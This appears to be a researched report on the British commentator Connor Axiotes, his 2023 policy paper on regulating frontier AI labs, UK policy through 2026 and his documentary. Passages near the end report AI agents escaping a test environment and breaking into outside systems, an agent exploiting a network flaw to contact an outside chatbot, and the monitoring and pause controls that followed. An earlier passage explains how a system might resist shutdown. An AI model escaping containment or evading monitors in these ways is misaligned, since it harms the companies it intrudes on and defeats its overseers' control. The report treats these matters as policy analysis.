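# Connor Axiotes on the AGI race and the frontier labs

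## Who Connor Axiotes is and what he argued before autumn 2023

Connor Axiotes is a British communications adviser turned film producer who argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence is dangerous. In a funding proposal for the documentary *Making God*, Axiotes (2025) wrote that the leading AI companies seem to put capabilities ahead of safety, that international cooperation seems to be breaking down, and that technical work on controlling AI may not succeed in time. He wants governments and the public to act before then. He does not oppose the technology itself, and he grants in the same proposal that advanced AI could change the world for the better if it is developed correctly and suitably regulated.

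Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks generally. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. Axiotes does not always distinguish the two. The policy paper *Tipping Point* (Axiotes and Bolland, 2023) defines them in a single entry, as systems that at minimum exceed human competence in every kind of task they share with people. This is a demanding definition of AGI, and it means that the paper's warnings about one usually apply to the other.

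A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Race dynamics are the pressure on rival labs or states to move faster and take less care because others might get there first. Even managers who would happily spend another half-year on testing face this pressure, because they may lose customers and investors to a competitor that won't wait.

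Axiotes and Bolland use "alignment" to mean both making an AI system do what its creator or user intended and making it conform to human values. A model that helps its user design a pathogen meets the first standard but fails the second. They worry about misaligned systems because of what AI safety researchers call instrumental goals. Extra resources and continued operation will help a capable system whatever its ultimate goal, so a system with a slightly wrong goal might gather resources and resist shutdown even though nobody programmed it to do either.

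### Career and written record

Axiotes came to AI from politics. According to the author note in *Tipping Point*, published in September 2023, he was first senior communications officer for a member of Parliament, then director of communications at the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, and then strategic communications lead at Conjecture, which the note describes as the largest AI safety company in the UK. In 2024 he did media work for the then prime minister. His own career summary also lists an undated role as senior communications adviser to a cabinet minister.

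Pre-production of the film *Making God* began in March 2024, according to accounts Axiotes posted on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. He recalls discussing the film with Esben Kran while both were at Apart Research, an AI safety research group. He has since worked as its executive producer and founded the production company Tail End Films with its director, Mike Narouei. In late 2026 the film was nearly finished but unreleased.

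This background explains much about his arguments. Axiotes specializes in getting politicians and audiences to pay attention, and his early remarks on AI are mostly about whom legislators listen to and what the public can be persuaded to care about. He takes his technical premises largely from others.

The small quotable record from before autumn 2023 consists of a few comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Substack newsletter called *Rules of the Game*, and publications from the think tank that employed him. By his own account, his posts on X for Conjecture and the Adam Smith Institute drew millions of impressions, and he appeared on television several times, but the record includes neither the posts nor the broadcasts. Some of the forum comments are three or four sentences long. They look more like first thoughts than settled views, and are interesting mainly because they show how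 early certain themes appear.

### Making the danger felt

The Effective Altruism Forum is the main discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members count AI among the most serious existential risks, meaning catastrophes from which humanity would never recover. One user wrote that they had worried about existential risk for a very long time but had never found the risk from AI intuitive, and asked for stories that would help. The replies to the post, *What AI take over movies or books will scare me into taking*, included the films *Ex Machina* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk.

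After looking at the list, Axiotes concluded that the world probably needed more of this material if one wanted to "scare people", a phrase he put in quotation marks himself. He wrote that there was already plenty of "great (and dense)" video and blog content on the technical aspects, and he wanted more that makes people picture an AI doing something terrible. The comment probably dates from the winter of 2022–23, because it sits in his posting history between a remark on Andrew Mitchell's arrival as development minister in late 2022 and his own preparations for a conference in February 2023.

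The diagnosis was plausible, because the person who asked the question already accepted the argument intellectually and remained unmoved, so another explanatory video would have done little. But people can be frightened without understanding the threat, and others in the thread cared about that. One thought the public still pictured evil robots out of *Terminator*, and recommended the film *Upgrade* because its threat is malicious software. Another wanted stories in which power grids or other infrastructure fail because someone has specified a system's goal badly, or because many automated systems go wrong together. Both wanted the mechanism to be accurate. Axiotes did not take up that point, though accuracy matters for anyone with political aims, because a public afraid of the wrong thing may well demand the wrong remedy.

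His employer, the Adam Smith Institute, was writing in much the same tone. Its post *Why Existential Risks are really really bad* starts with stubbed toes and *Love Island* and works up to human extinction. The post appeared some time after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, around the time Axiotes ran the institute's communications, and is more a think tank publication than a personal statement. It is the fullest account from his circle in those months of why a British government should care about these risks.

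The institute argues that some events could kill or cripple so many people, perhaps 99 per cent or more, that humanity might never recover. It lists climate disaster, nuclear war, engineered or natural pathogens, and AI that becomes at least as clever as people and does not act in their interests. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, puts the chance of such an event this century at one in six. Governments still underprepare, it says, partly because the event is unlikely in any given term and partly because spending on public services wins votes at the next election. Borrowing from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, the institute proposes a government chief risk officer and a "three lines of defence" model that would make clear who in Whitehall is responsible for which risk.

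The post compares this risk to getting into a car today with a one-in-six chance of dying on the journey. But the car journey puts all the risk in one day, while the post's figure covers a century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, one in six comes to about 0.18 per cent a year, or a little under one per cent across a five-year parliament. That is still frightening for the collapse of civilisation, but it is low enough for a minister to leave to the next minister. The lower figure therefore supports the post's point about short-termism better than the car comparison does.

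The post also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," to argue that survival comes before every other policy. Russell uses the line to explain instrumental goals. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. That point would have been more useful here, because the post offers only a joke about paperclips to explain why a clever machine would turn on people. The post was still a notable change of subject for a free-market think tank. The institute's earlier work on AI had dealt with jobs, and the post says that this focus was right but that it was time to think harder about extinction.

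### Which lab should have the government's ear

In February 2023 Axiotes was preparing for his first visit to San Francisco, for the effective altruism conference EA Global. He described himself on the forum as working in politics and economic policy in London. The conference ran in the Bay Area from 24 to 26 February, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *EA Global* listing. His most revealing comment from this period was a reply to an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that appeared on the conference's opening day.

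Karnofsky (2023), in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, was nervous about most ways governments might get involved. He thought they find it harder than companies do to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also thought they lean too readily towards what he called the competition frame, in which the danger is another country building powerful AI first, rather than the caution frame, in which the systems could endanger everyone at once. So he suggested modest steps: training officials, funding alignment research, gathering intelligence on AI capabilities abroad, and building relationships with leading AI researchers and organisations so that future crises go relatively smoothly.

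Axiotes quoted Karnofsky's advice to governments about relationships and asked whether the labs had neglected their side. He said the labs should cultivate direct contact with legislators and their closest advisers. If AI development became frightening, labs that had already built such contacts would be better placed to make "safety-based asks" of a government. He said OpenAI was arguably the best-connected lab, and asked whether his readers would choose it to shape safety policy or would prefer a more diverse mix that included labs "more interested in the safety side". If they preferred the mix, he argued, those other labs needed to start building contacts now.

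This is an accurate description of how lobbying works, and the remark about OpenAI was soon borne out when its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at the US Senate's hearing on artificial intelligence in May 2023. The argument's weak point is the assumption that a safety-minded lab stays safety-minded once it has access. A company with access to a minister can ask for stricter rules or for rules that suit its own products, and a minister without technical staff will struggle to tell the difference. Axiotes proposed to deal with one lab's influence by adding the influence of others. That helps if the labs disagree in public and officials can learn from the disagreement, but much less where the labs share an interest, as they do in avoiding costly restrictions.

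People at the same conference were discussing this danger. *Some Things I Heard about AI Governance at EAG*, a write-up by the forum user utilistrutil, dated 28 February 2023 on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, repeats a rumour about Meta and Microsoft in Europe. Meta reportedly opposed government oversight outright, while Microsoft professed to want regulation and then proposed definitions so broad that they would cover PyTorch, a standard programming tool, which turned the rest of the industry against regulation. This is conference gossip and proves nothing about Microsoft, but it describes a way in which a friendly relationship with regulators can do more harm than open hostility. The write-up also says lobbying could leave government tests of AI models weaker than the ones labs would have adopted by themselves, though utilistrutil was not very worried about that.

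Another reader of Karnofsky's essay observed that government departments have different remits, which incline some to caution and others to competition. This bears on Axiotes's advice, because a lab that wants to be "closer to government" has to decide which part of government to approach. A business ministry and a civil contingencies unit would probably respond quite differently to the same request.

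The comment shows that Axiotes was then far from treating the labs as adversaries. He distrusted the idea of one company steering policy, but he wanted to solve this by including better companies in the discussions. Within about seven months he was working on strategic communications at Conjecture, roughly the type of company he had been urging to make friends in government.

### Monitoring, audits and the rules of the game

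Axiotes left a shorter note under utilistrutil's write-up. He said he had seen the conference very similarly, and that there had been substantial talk of an international monitoring system run by governments. It would look at everything from compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) to the labs' capabilities and risks. Axiotes reported the idea without arguing for it, but *Tipping Point* later recommended something close to it.

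Compute appeals to regulators because training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas. Of the proposals utilistrutil had heard, the mildest would require labs to report how much compute they use. A stricter version would give each lab a key to a set amount and make it apply for a new key when that ran out, and the strictest would impose a hard ceiling. Measuring compute is harder than it sounds. Algorithms also improve, so the same chips yield a more capable model each year, and a fixed ceiling becomes less restrictive unless somebody keeps lowering it.

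His other writing showed the same interest in how institutions work. He complained on the forum that effective altruists cared about better decisions inside institutions but said less about improving the institutions themselves, and tended to make only small changes to existing rules. His newsletter's title reflects this interest, since economists commonly call institutions "the rules of the game".

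The newsletter's archive lists three posts on AI between March and June 2023. The first, dated 30 March, is titled "Unaligned AI: a nuclear blast without the shell". In the subtitle, Axiotes calls safety work the only way into a world of abundance and concedes that Elon Musk "might be (somewhat) right". He was probably referring to an open letter Musk had just signed, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tying safety to abundance suited a writer from a pro-growth think tank because it made caution a condition of prosperity rather than an obstacle to it. "Only" is too strong for AI in general, since Axiotes and Bolland reckoned that nearly 99 per cent of AI models were harmless and useful, but the claim makes sense for the few systems powerful enough to do damage comparable to a nuclear blast.

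On 4 May, in "What if *this* time it's different?", he proposed a basic income, a regular cash payment, as a possible remedy if superhuman AI priced human labour out of the market. The title plays on economists' usual answer that workers displaced by machines eventually find other jobs. *Tipping Point*, in September, still gives that answer and asks for trials of a basic income to prepare for the worst case.

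The 1 June post is closest to his later policy work. Its subtitle recommends third-party auditors, bodies independent of the lab that built a model, as "a good start to tracking potentially harmful systems". In a process Utilistrutil had sketched, researchers would devise a benchmark for a dangerous capability and test whether a model has it. If it does, they would test how the model is disposed to behave, and an auditor would verify the results. ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, expected the labs to cooperate even with burdensome evaluations. Utilistrutil thought this opportunity might be brief, because labs most readily accept limits on abilities they still consider speculative.

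The second half of that procedure is much harder than the first. An auditor can find out whether a model can write working malware by asking it to. The auditor can't find out as easily whether a highly capable model would turn against its users, and utilistrutil wondered whether anyone who knew how to test for that would already have solved alignment.

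## 2023: competition between labs as a reason for regulation

The Adam Smith Institute published *Tipping Point* in September 2023, two months before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Axiotes wrote it with Eddie Bolland, a former research assistant at the institute who was by then a first-year undergraduate at Oxford. Because they wrote it together for a think tank, one can't attribute any particular line to Axiotes alone. Much of the paper concerns growth, visas, housing and medicine. The argument about competition between labs takes up only a few sentences, but it is the paper's main reason for regulating the labs.

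### Why a lab will not slow down alone

Axiotes and Bolland describe the race between labs as a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. Here they follow Clark and Hadfield (2020), who add in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that making large AI systems safe is expensive and difficult, and that governments may hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind other countries.

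Bolland had made the argument at more length on his own that spring, in *AI has officially entered the zeitgeist*, published by Comment Central. He wrote that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for over six months of safety checks, and asked whether it would do so again if a rival might reach AGI first. He compared the race to the building of the atomic bomb, which some scientists feared might set off a chain reaction that would destroy the world. By Bolland's account, the fear that Germany would build the bomb first was used to justify that risk, although Germany had already given up.

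An example made up for this report illustrates the logic. Two labs compete for a prize of 100 and split it if they tie. Testing costs a lab 10, and a lab that tests loses the race to one that doesn't. Each untested model costs each lab 20, perhaps because accidents turn customers against AI in general.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −30, B gets 80 |
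| **Lab A skips testing** | A gets 80, B gets −30 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If Lab A expects Lab B to test, A gets 40 by testing and 80 by skipping. If A expects B to skip, A loses 30 by testing and gains 10 by skipping. Skipping is better by 40 in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both skip and get 10 each when they could have had 40 each by both testing. A promise to test would not help, since each lab would gain 40 by breaking it.

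A regulator can change this by making testing compulsory and imposing a fine of more than 40 on any lab that skips it. Both labs then test and get 40 each, which leaves them better off than before. A lab might therefore sincerely ask for a rule that binds its competitors as well as itself.

The rule fails if Lab B is outside the regulator's jurisdiction. B skips testing and gains 80, while A obeys the law and loses 30. A would prefer no rules, and will probably lobby for that or move abroad. The world may still be safer with one untested model instead of two, but the country that regulates first imposes a loss on its own lab for a benefit that everyone shares.

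The example also depends on how much of the damage the labs themselves suffer. If each untested model did both labs more than 60 in damage, testing would be the better choice whatever the other lab did. A lab that expected an untested system to destroy it would therefore test without a regulator requiring it. The argument for regulation is strongest where the harm falls mainly on other people, or where labs underestimate it.

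Axiotes and Bolland apply similar reasoning to governments. They are sceptical of a British state project to build superintelligence, partly because private labs would have moved on by the time it produced anything, and partly because it might worsen the race, as countries less concerned about safety pressed ahead with dangerous models. If ministers insisted on a national model, Axiotes and Bolland would reserve it for safety research and public services. The worry about a race seems exaggerated for Britain. By their figures, the country's stock of compute was about 1,000 specialised chips, and OpenAI had used 25 times as much compute to train GPT-4. An American or Chinese state project would be much more likely to alarm other governments.

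### The remedies

The mildest proposal is a duty to report, which Axiotes and Bolland borrow from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Before training, a lab would tell the government how much compute it expected to use and would predict the model's abilities from the results of smaller models. During training, it would report any large change in compute and any alarming test result, such as a new and dangerous ability. Before release, it would report the finished model's test results, the compute used, the compute needed to run the model and any plans for further training. After release, it would report newly discovered high-risk abilities and large changes in the compute needed to run the model. Officials could compare the early prediction with the results, and a model that far exceeded its forecast would be a warning that its developers don't understand it well.

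Reporting alone would not stop a dangerous training run, so the two also want high-risk runs to require advance approval. The idea comes from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), in which Baker "optimistically" imagined that a few leading AI countries might agree on it. A lab would have to satisfy an excellent and independent safety auditor before starting a run above some threshold, for instance of compute. Careless labs then could not overtake careful ones, at least in those countries.

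Axiotes and Bolland leave out "optimistically" and suggest placing the system in the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had set up that year. This makes the scheme sound much closer to happening than it was. The taskforce could perhaps approve British training runs, but Axiotes and Bolland themselves say that most of the largest runs happened in the United States.

They would also make third-party audits compulsory for the largest and riskiest runs. Auditors would test a model before and after release, and the public would learn of any harms or failures. A lab could add its own checks but could not use them to replace the audits. The auditors would need complete access to the model and its training data, because ARC Evals had tested an older version of GPT-4 without all the data it needed. Beth Barnes, a researcher at ARC Evals, wanted labs to pass a test before making a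 model more capable, as well as before release, since use inside a lab could be almost as risky.

OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered for these early tests, which Axiotes and Bolland called promising and a precedent for cooperation by the top labs. But their own argument about competition gives a reason to doubt that such cooperation would last. A lab can easily volunteer for an audit that causes little disruption, but it is more tempted to refuse one that might delay an important release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that this doubt was soon justified. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the government's new AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park.

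The proposal most typical of a free-market think tank is the regulatory market, in which private regulators compete to achieve safety outcomes that the government sets. In Clark and Hadfield's design, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company must buy the services of one of them, but may switch to another that is cheaper or more efficient. The government keeps measuring the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator that is too lenient with its customers. Private regulators could pay engineers more than a ministry can and revise their methods faster than Parliament revises a law.

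The scheme is clever but suits frontier AI badly. Clark and Hadfield warn that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given type of AI, and Axiotes and Bolland name only three top labs. A regulator with three customers loses a third of its income if one leaves, so it has a strong reason to keep each of them happy. Clark and Hadfield count the credit rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis among the failures of private oversight. Governments would also find it hard to measure how well AI regulators perform. A government can count car accidents and revoke a regulator's licence when there are too many, but it can't wait for a few catastrophes to find out which AI regulator is doing a poor job.

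The last remedy deals with labs that the rules would not cover. Axiotes and Bolland proposed that Britain lead the creation of an International Agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would run the monitoring and audits in member countries. It would also set safety standards, give technical advice, support research and plan for emergencies. They wanted to invite rivals as well as allies. The nuclear agency took eight years to produce its first rules, and they doubted that the world could wait that long for rules on AI.

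The nuclear record gives them some support. Under the nuclear treaties, countries declare their material and inspectors verify the declarations. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest of these systems. An earlier, weaker one concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite it. The equivalent danger for AI is an undeclared data centre. Baker thought the difficulties manageable if governments first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing commercial or military secrets, and began with a limited system they could expand later. Axiotes and Bolland repeat both conditions. Neither condition covers a country that refuses to join, and Baker says in a footnote that such a country would have to be cautious, far behind, deterred or otherwise blocked.

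### An "AI superpower" that fears a race

The same paper is also a plan to make Britain an "AI superpower", and Axiotes and Bolland promise that the country can "have our cake and eat it". They want a permissive regime for innovation, a corporation tax rate well below 25 per cent and a "British Compute Reserve". The government would spend £1 billion over five years on discounted computing through the reserve, and up to £10 billion if demand were high enough.

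Some of these proposals are compatible with their fears. Non-profit groups working on safety would get the largest computing subsidies, and universities would get public computing power for safety research. Cheap computing for a hospital's diagnostic software has nothing to do with a race to superintelligence. But they also want more AI companies of all kinds to set up in Britain, and they regret that Google DeepMind trains its largest models in the United States. A tax cut for frontier labs would make winning the race more valuable. If the prize in the worked example rises from 100 to 120, the gain from skipping tests rises from 40 to 50, so the fine has to rise too.

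A reasonable reply is that a lab moving from California to Britain does not add a competitor, and it brings its training runs within reach of British inspectors. Someone who wants to regulate frontier labs therefore has good reason to want them nearby. But a lab attracted by light rules has little reason to stay when those rules tighten, and a government that has just courted the lab will be slow to tighten them. The paper does not say how ministers should choose when attracting labs conflicts with regulating them.

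Axiotes and Bolland are also rather trusting of the labs. They approvingly cite Sam Altman's Senate testimony, in which he proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. For their international agency's powers, they cite a blog post by Altman and two OpenAI colleagues. Altman may have been sincere, since a lab in a race does better if every lab has to test. But an established company can also profit from licences that newcomers struggle to obtain, and a company with that motive would say much the same in a Senate hearing. A better test of sincerity is whether the company still supports the rule when a legislature is about to pass it.

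Axiotes had a closer interest, because the paper lists his employer, Conjecture, among Britain's "brilliant" AI firms. The author note discloses his job, and the mention is minor, one name in a list of five. Still, he and Bolland propose giving private firms focused on AI safety access to any national model, and Conjecture might well have benefited from that. The same list includes Google DeepMind, which the paper says ultimately aims to build superintelligence. By 2025, Axiotes was much more critical of the labs.

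### The free-market objection

Other free-marketeers thought such warnings were themselves dangerous. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned in a speech that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, but said Britain would not rush to regulate. Matthew Lesh of the Institute of Economic Affairs, another free-market think tank, welcomed the decision not to rush. He argued that precautionary overregulation could hinder progress, drive away investment and make Britain "an AI backwater". He accepted that safety measures would be necessary, but wanted them to tackle specific problems as they arose. Lesh was responding to Sunak and not to *Tipping Point*, but his objection applies to both.

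Axiotes and Bolland partly shared this view. They thought the European Union's AI Act went too far, and quoted an estimate that it would cost €31 billion over five years. Their implied answer to Lesh was that the strict rules would apply only to the largest and riskiest systems, not to the great majority of AI models, and that waiting for problems to arise is a poor policy if one of them could be an existential catastrophe. They also called regulatory markets "a market solution for a market externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, and many free-market economists accept that governments may have to act on such costs.

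The disagreement is mostly about whether smaller AI incidents will warn us before a larger one. The events of 2026 support both sides a little. AI agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems, and the world recovered, so there were specific problems to learn from, as Lesh had hoped. But people can learn from incidents only if they hear about them, and Britain still had no law requiring labs to report them.

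### What Britain adopted

By late 2026 Britain had adopted none of the compulsory measures for frontier labs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published that November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The MPs list ten gaps, and several match what Axiotes and Bolland had asked for three years earlier. The government had no statutory right of access to models, no independent check on labs' safety claims, too little control over training and no power to halt a release. There was also no regulatory market, because no law obliged labs to buy regulation.

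Britain had a voluntary version of the audits instead. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, with £100 million and a brief to test advanced models (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the main developers also promised to write safety frameworks for their most powerful systems. The government had announced the Bletchley summit and set up the taskforce before *Tipping Point* appeared, so the paper did not prompt either.

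The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models. A year later it had not introduced any, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing American investment. The same government agreed to almost all of a 50-point plan for AI infrastructure, skills and adoption. Ministers of both parties found it easier to pursue the growth that Axiotes and Bolland wanted than the restraints they wanted.

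Ministers began to act, hesitantly, in the autumn of 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned a global code on AI through the G20 group of large economies. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Parliament passes it in that form, it will be the closest yet to the compulsory audits of 2023. An international agency seemed further off, and the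 Commons committee was still gathering evidence on how Britain might secure a global convention in 2027.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that companies in the United States and China do most of the work, and that Britain might lose access to their products if it passed such a law. This again raises the problem of labs outside the rules. Britain could ban the sale of untested models, but a foreign lab would change its behaviour only if losing its British customers cost it more than it gained by skipping the tests. Ritchie and colleagues concede that Britain's market is small enough for companies to leave.

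In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, which he wrote alone in 2026, Ritchie still favoured a British regulator. He pointed out that the institute can't compel companies to cooperate or to fix what its testers find, and that companies may become less willing to share their models as those models grow more dangerous. He would start by enforcing the promises the labs made in Seoul. Because the labs had already accepted these rules, they would have little reason to leave Britain over them, but the rules might also do little to slow them down.

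## 2025: the charge that labs put capabilities before safety

In September 2023, Axiotes and Bolland welcomed the labs' offers to let outsiders test their models. By April 2025, when Axiotes posted the funding proposal for *Making God*, whistleblowers from the labs were among the people he most wanted to interview.

In the proposal, Axiotes sets out a "basic model" of why the world needs the film. He hopes that well-governed AGI can do great good, but he worries that companies favour capabilities over safety, that governments are failing to cooperate, and that alignment research may come too late.

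These worries cover the main ways the race could end safely. Companies could hold themselves back, governments could agree to restrain them, or researchers could solve alignment so quickly that the speed of the race mattered less. Axiotes's case for alarm would be weaker if any of these looked likely. He writes "we", for himself and Narouei, and hedges each worry with "seem" or "might". He offers donors little evidence for any of them.

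The 2023 paper had mostly described labs as caught in a collective action problem, whereas a charge about priorities implies that they have a choice. The difference matters for policy because a company that wants to be careful but is held back by competition should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, while one that prefers capabilities will fight it. Still, Axiotes had not broken with the labs. He promised an "objective and truth-seeking approach" and was in touch with Anthropic's press team about interviewing Jack Clark, one of its founders.

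### The first interviews

Axiotes and Narouei filmed five interviews in about two weeks that spring. Axiotes asked the questions, and Narouei ran the camera alone. Axiotes's notes mostly list topics rather than answers, so they are better evidence of his interests than of his guests' arguments.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, talked about the races between labs and between the United States and China, and about a "race to the bottom" on safety. He hoped developers would slow down a bit to get this right. Holly Elmore, executive director of Pause AI US, wanted development to pause altogether. She spoke while handing out leaflets in Dolores Park in San Francisco, where most passers-by smiled and walked on. Heather-Rose, who works on government affairs for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, discussed deepfakes and lost jobs.

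The updated *Making God* proposal (Axiotes, 2025) records that in May they filmed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claim that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Axiotes can't have agreed with all of these people, because Lifland had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and Marcus thought such forecasts far too confident. So the interview with Elmore doesn't show that Axiotes wanted a pause.

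### Who can tell a chief executive to stop

Axiotes promised to put "a spotlight on the CEOs" and to look at the individuals driving the race. A film needs characters, and Sam Altman is an obvious one. But this focus is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument that competition pushes any manager to cut testing. If that argument is right, a new chief executive would probably behave much like the old one. Individuals matter more if a lab has some room to choose, and then it also matters who can overrule them.

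Two of the five guests, Rose Chan Loui and Ellen Aprill of the University of California, Los Angeles, are experts on nonprofit law. Chan Loui discussed OpenAI's history as a nonprofit, Altman's firing and Anthropic's legal form. Aprill discussed the missions that nonprofits write into their founding documents, and how to value a nonprofit AI lab. The valuation matters because American law generally requires a charity to keep its assets for its charitable purpose, so a charity that gives up control of a company must be paid a fair price for that control. Nobody knows what the fair price would be for a company that might build AGI.

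OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money, but it capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge, so the board could in principle put the mission before profit. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board never showed that the dispute was about safety, but the episode suggests that legal control gives a board little power if employees and investors can leave.

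When Axiotes interviewed the two scholars, OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed the restructuring in October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 per cent. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. This was a better result than critics had feared, though largely the same people sat on both boards at first.

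The business became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They can therefore give up profit for safety without failing in their duty to shareholders. But the law does not require them to favour safety, and only shareholders can sue over how they strike the balance. Anthropic also has a trust with the right to elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

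Neither structure removes the commercial pressure. By August 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After the sale, delaying a model would lose them customers and quite possibly lower their share price on the day they announced the delay.

### Do the labs put capabilities first?

The charge is more interesting as a claim that labs choose capabilities over safety when the two conflict than as a claim about spending. It is almost trivially true that labs spend more on building models than on making them safe.

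Axiotes planned to interview Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times*, who had just reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models, after once giving them months. People need time to find out what an unfamiliar model can do, and some dangerous abilities may not show up in the first week. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, though, because a lab can automate many of the tests. The report is good evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry, but weaker evidence of how much the hurry reduced safety, and it provides no evidence about other labs.

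OpenAI published new safety rules in its *Preparedness Framework* the same month. The company would not release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reached the "Critical" level, safeguards would also have to be in place during development. An internal advisory group would recommend safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, could reject its advice. OpenAI also reserved the right, under certain conditions, to loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

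A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models did. The extra monitoring shows that OpenAI was not indifferent to safety, but a company that put safety first would have had it in place before July.

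OpenAI soon had to stop again, after an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the monitoring system caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause a serious case if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this case fell under that rule, staff missed the limit by a long way.

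OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described a layered system of isolation, monitoring and safety reviews. A central control can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is an improvement, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order.

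During the September pause OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it might act without authorisation. This is the clearest case of the company choosing safety over a more capable product. Neither a law nor harm to an outside victim compelled it to do so.

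The pauses count against the strongest form of the charge. They also show a limit of the 2023 argument that labs won't slow down alone. That argument has an exception for a lab that expects to suffer enough of the damage itself, and OpenAI's agents had broken into parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Labs might not be as cautious when the harm falls mostly on others.

The labs' lobbying is better evidence for Axiotes's charge. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports the accusation and a reply from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who said he would prefer the country to have a policy and that the lack of one was "the big issue". Axiotes had listed Ball, then a White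 House adviser, as a possible guest in 2025. Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits in 2023, so OpenAI should have given the public a good explanation for opposing them in the states, although a company can want a national policy and still object to a badly written state bill.

### Alignment and international cooperation

The worry about alignment has held up better than the other two, partly because people inside the labs now share it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). Scaling means training models with ever more compute.

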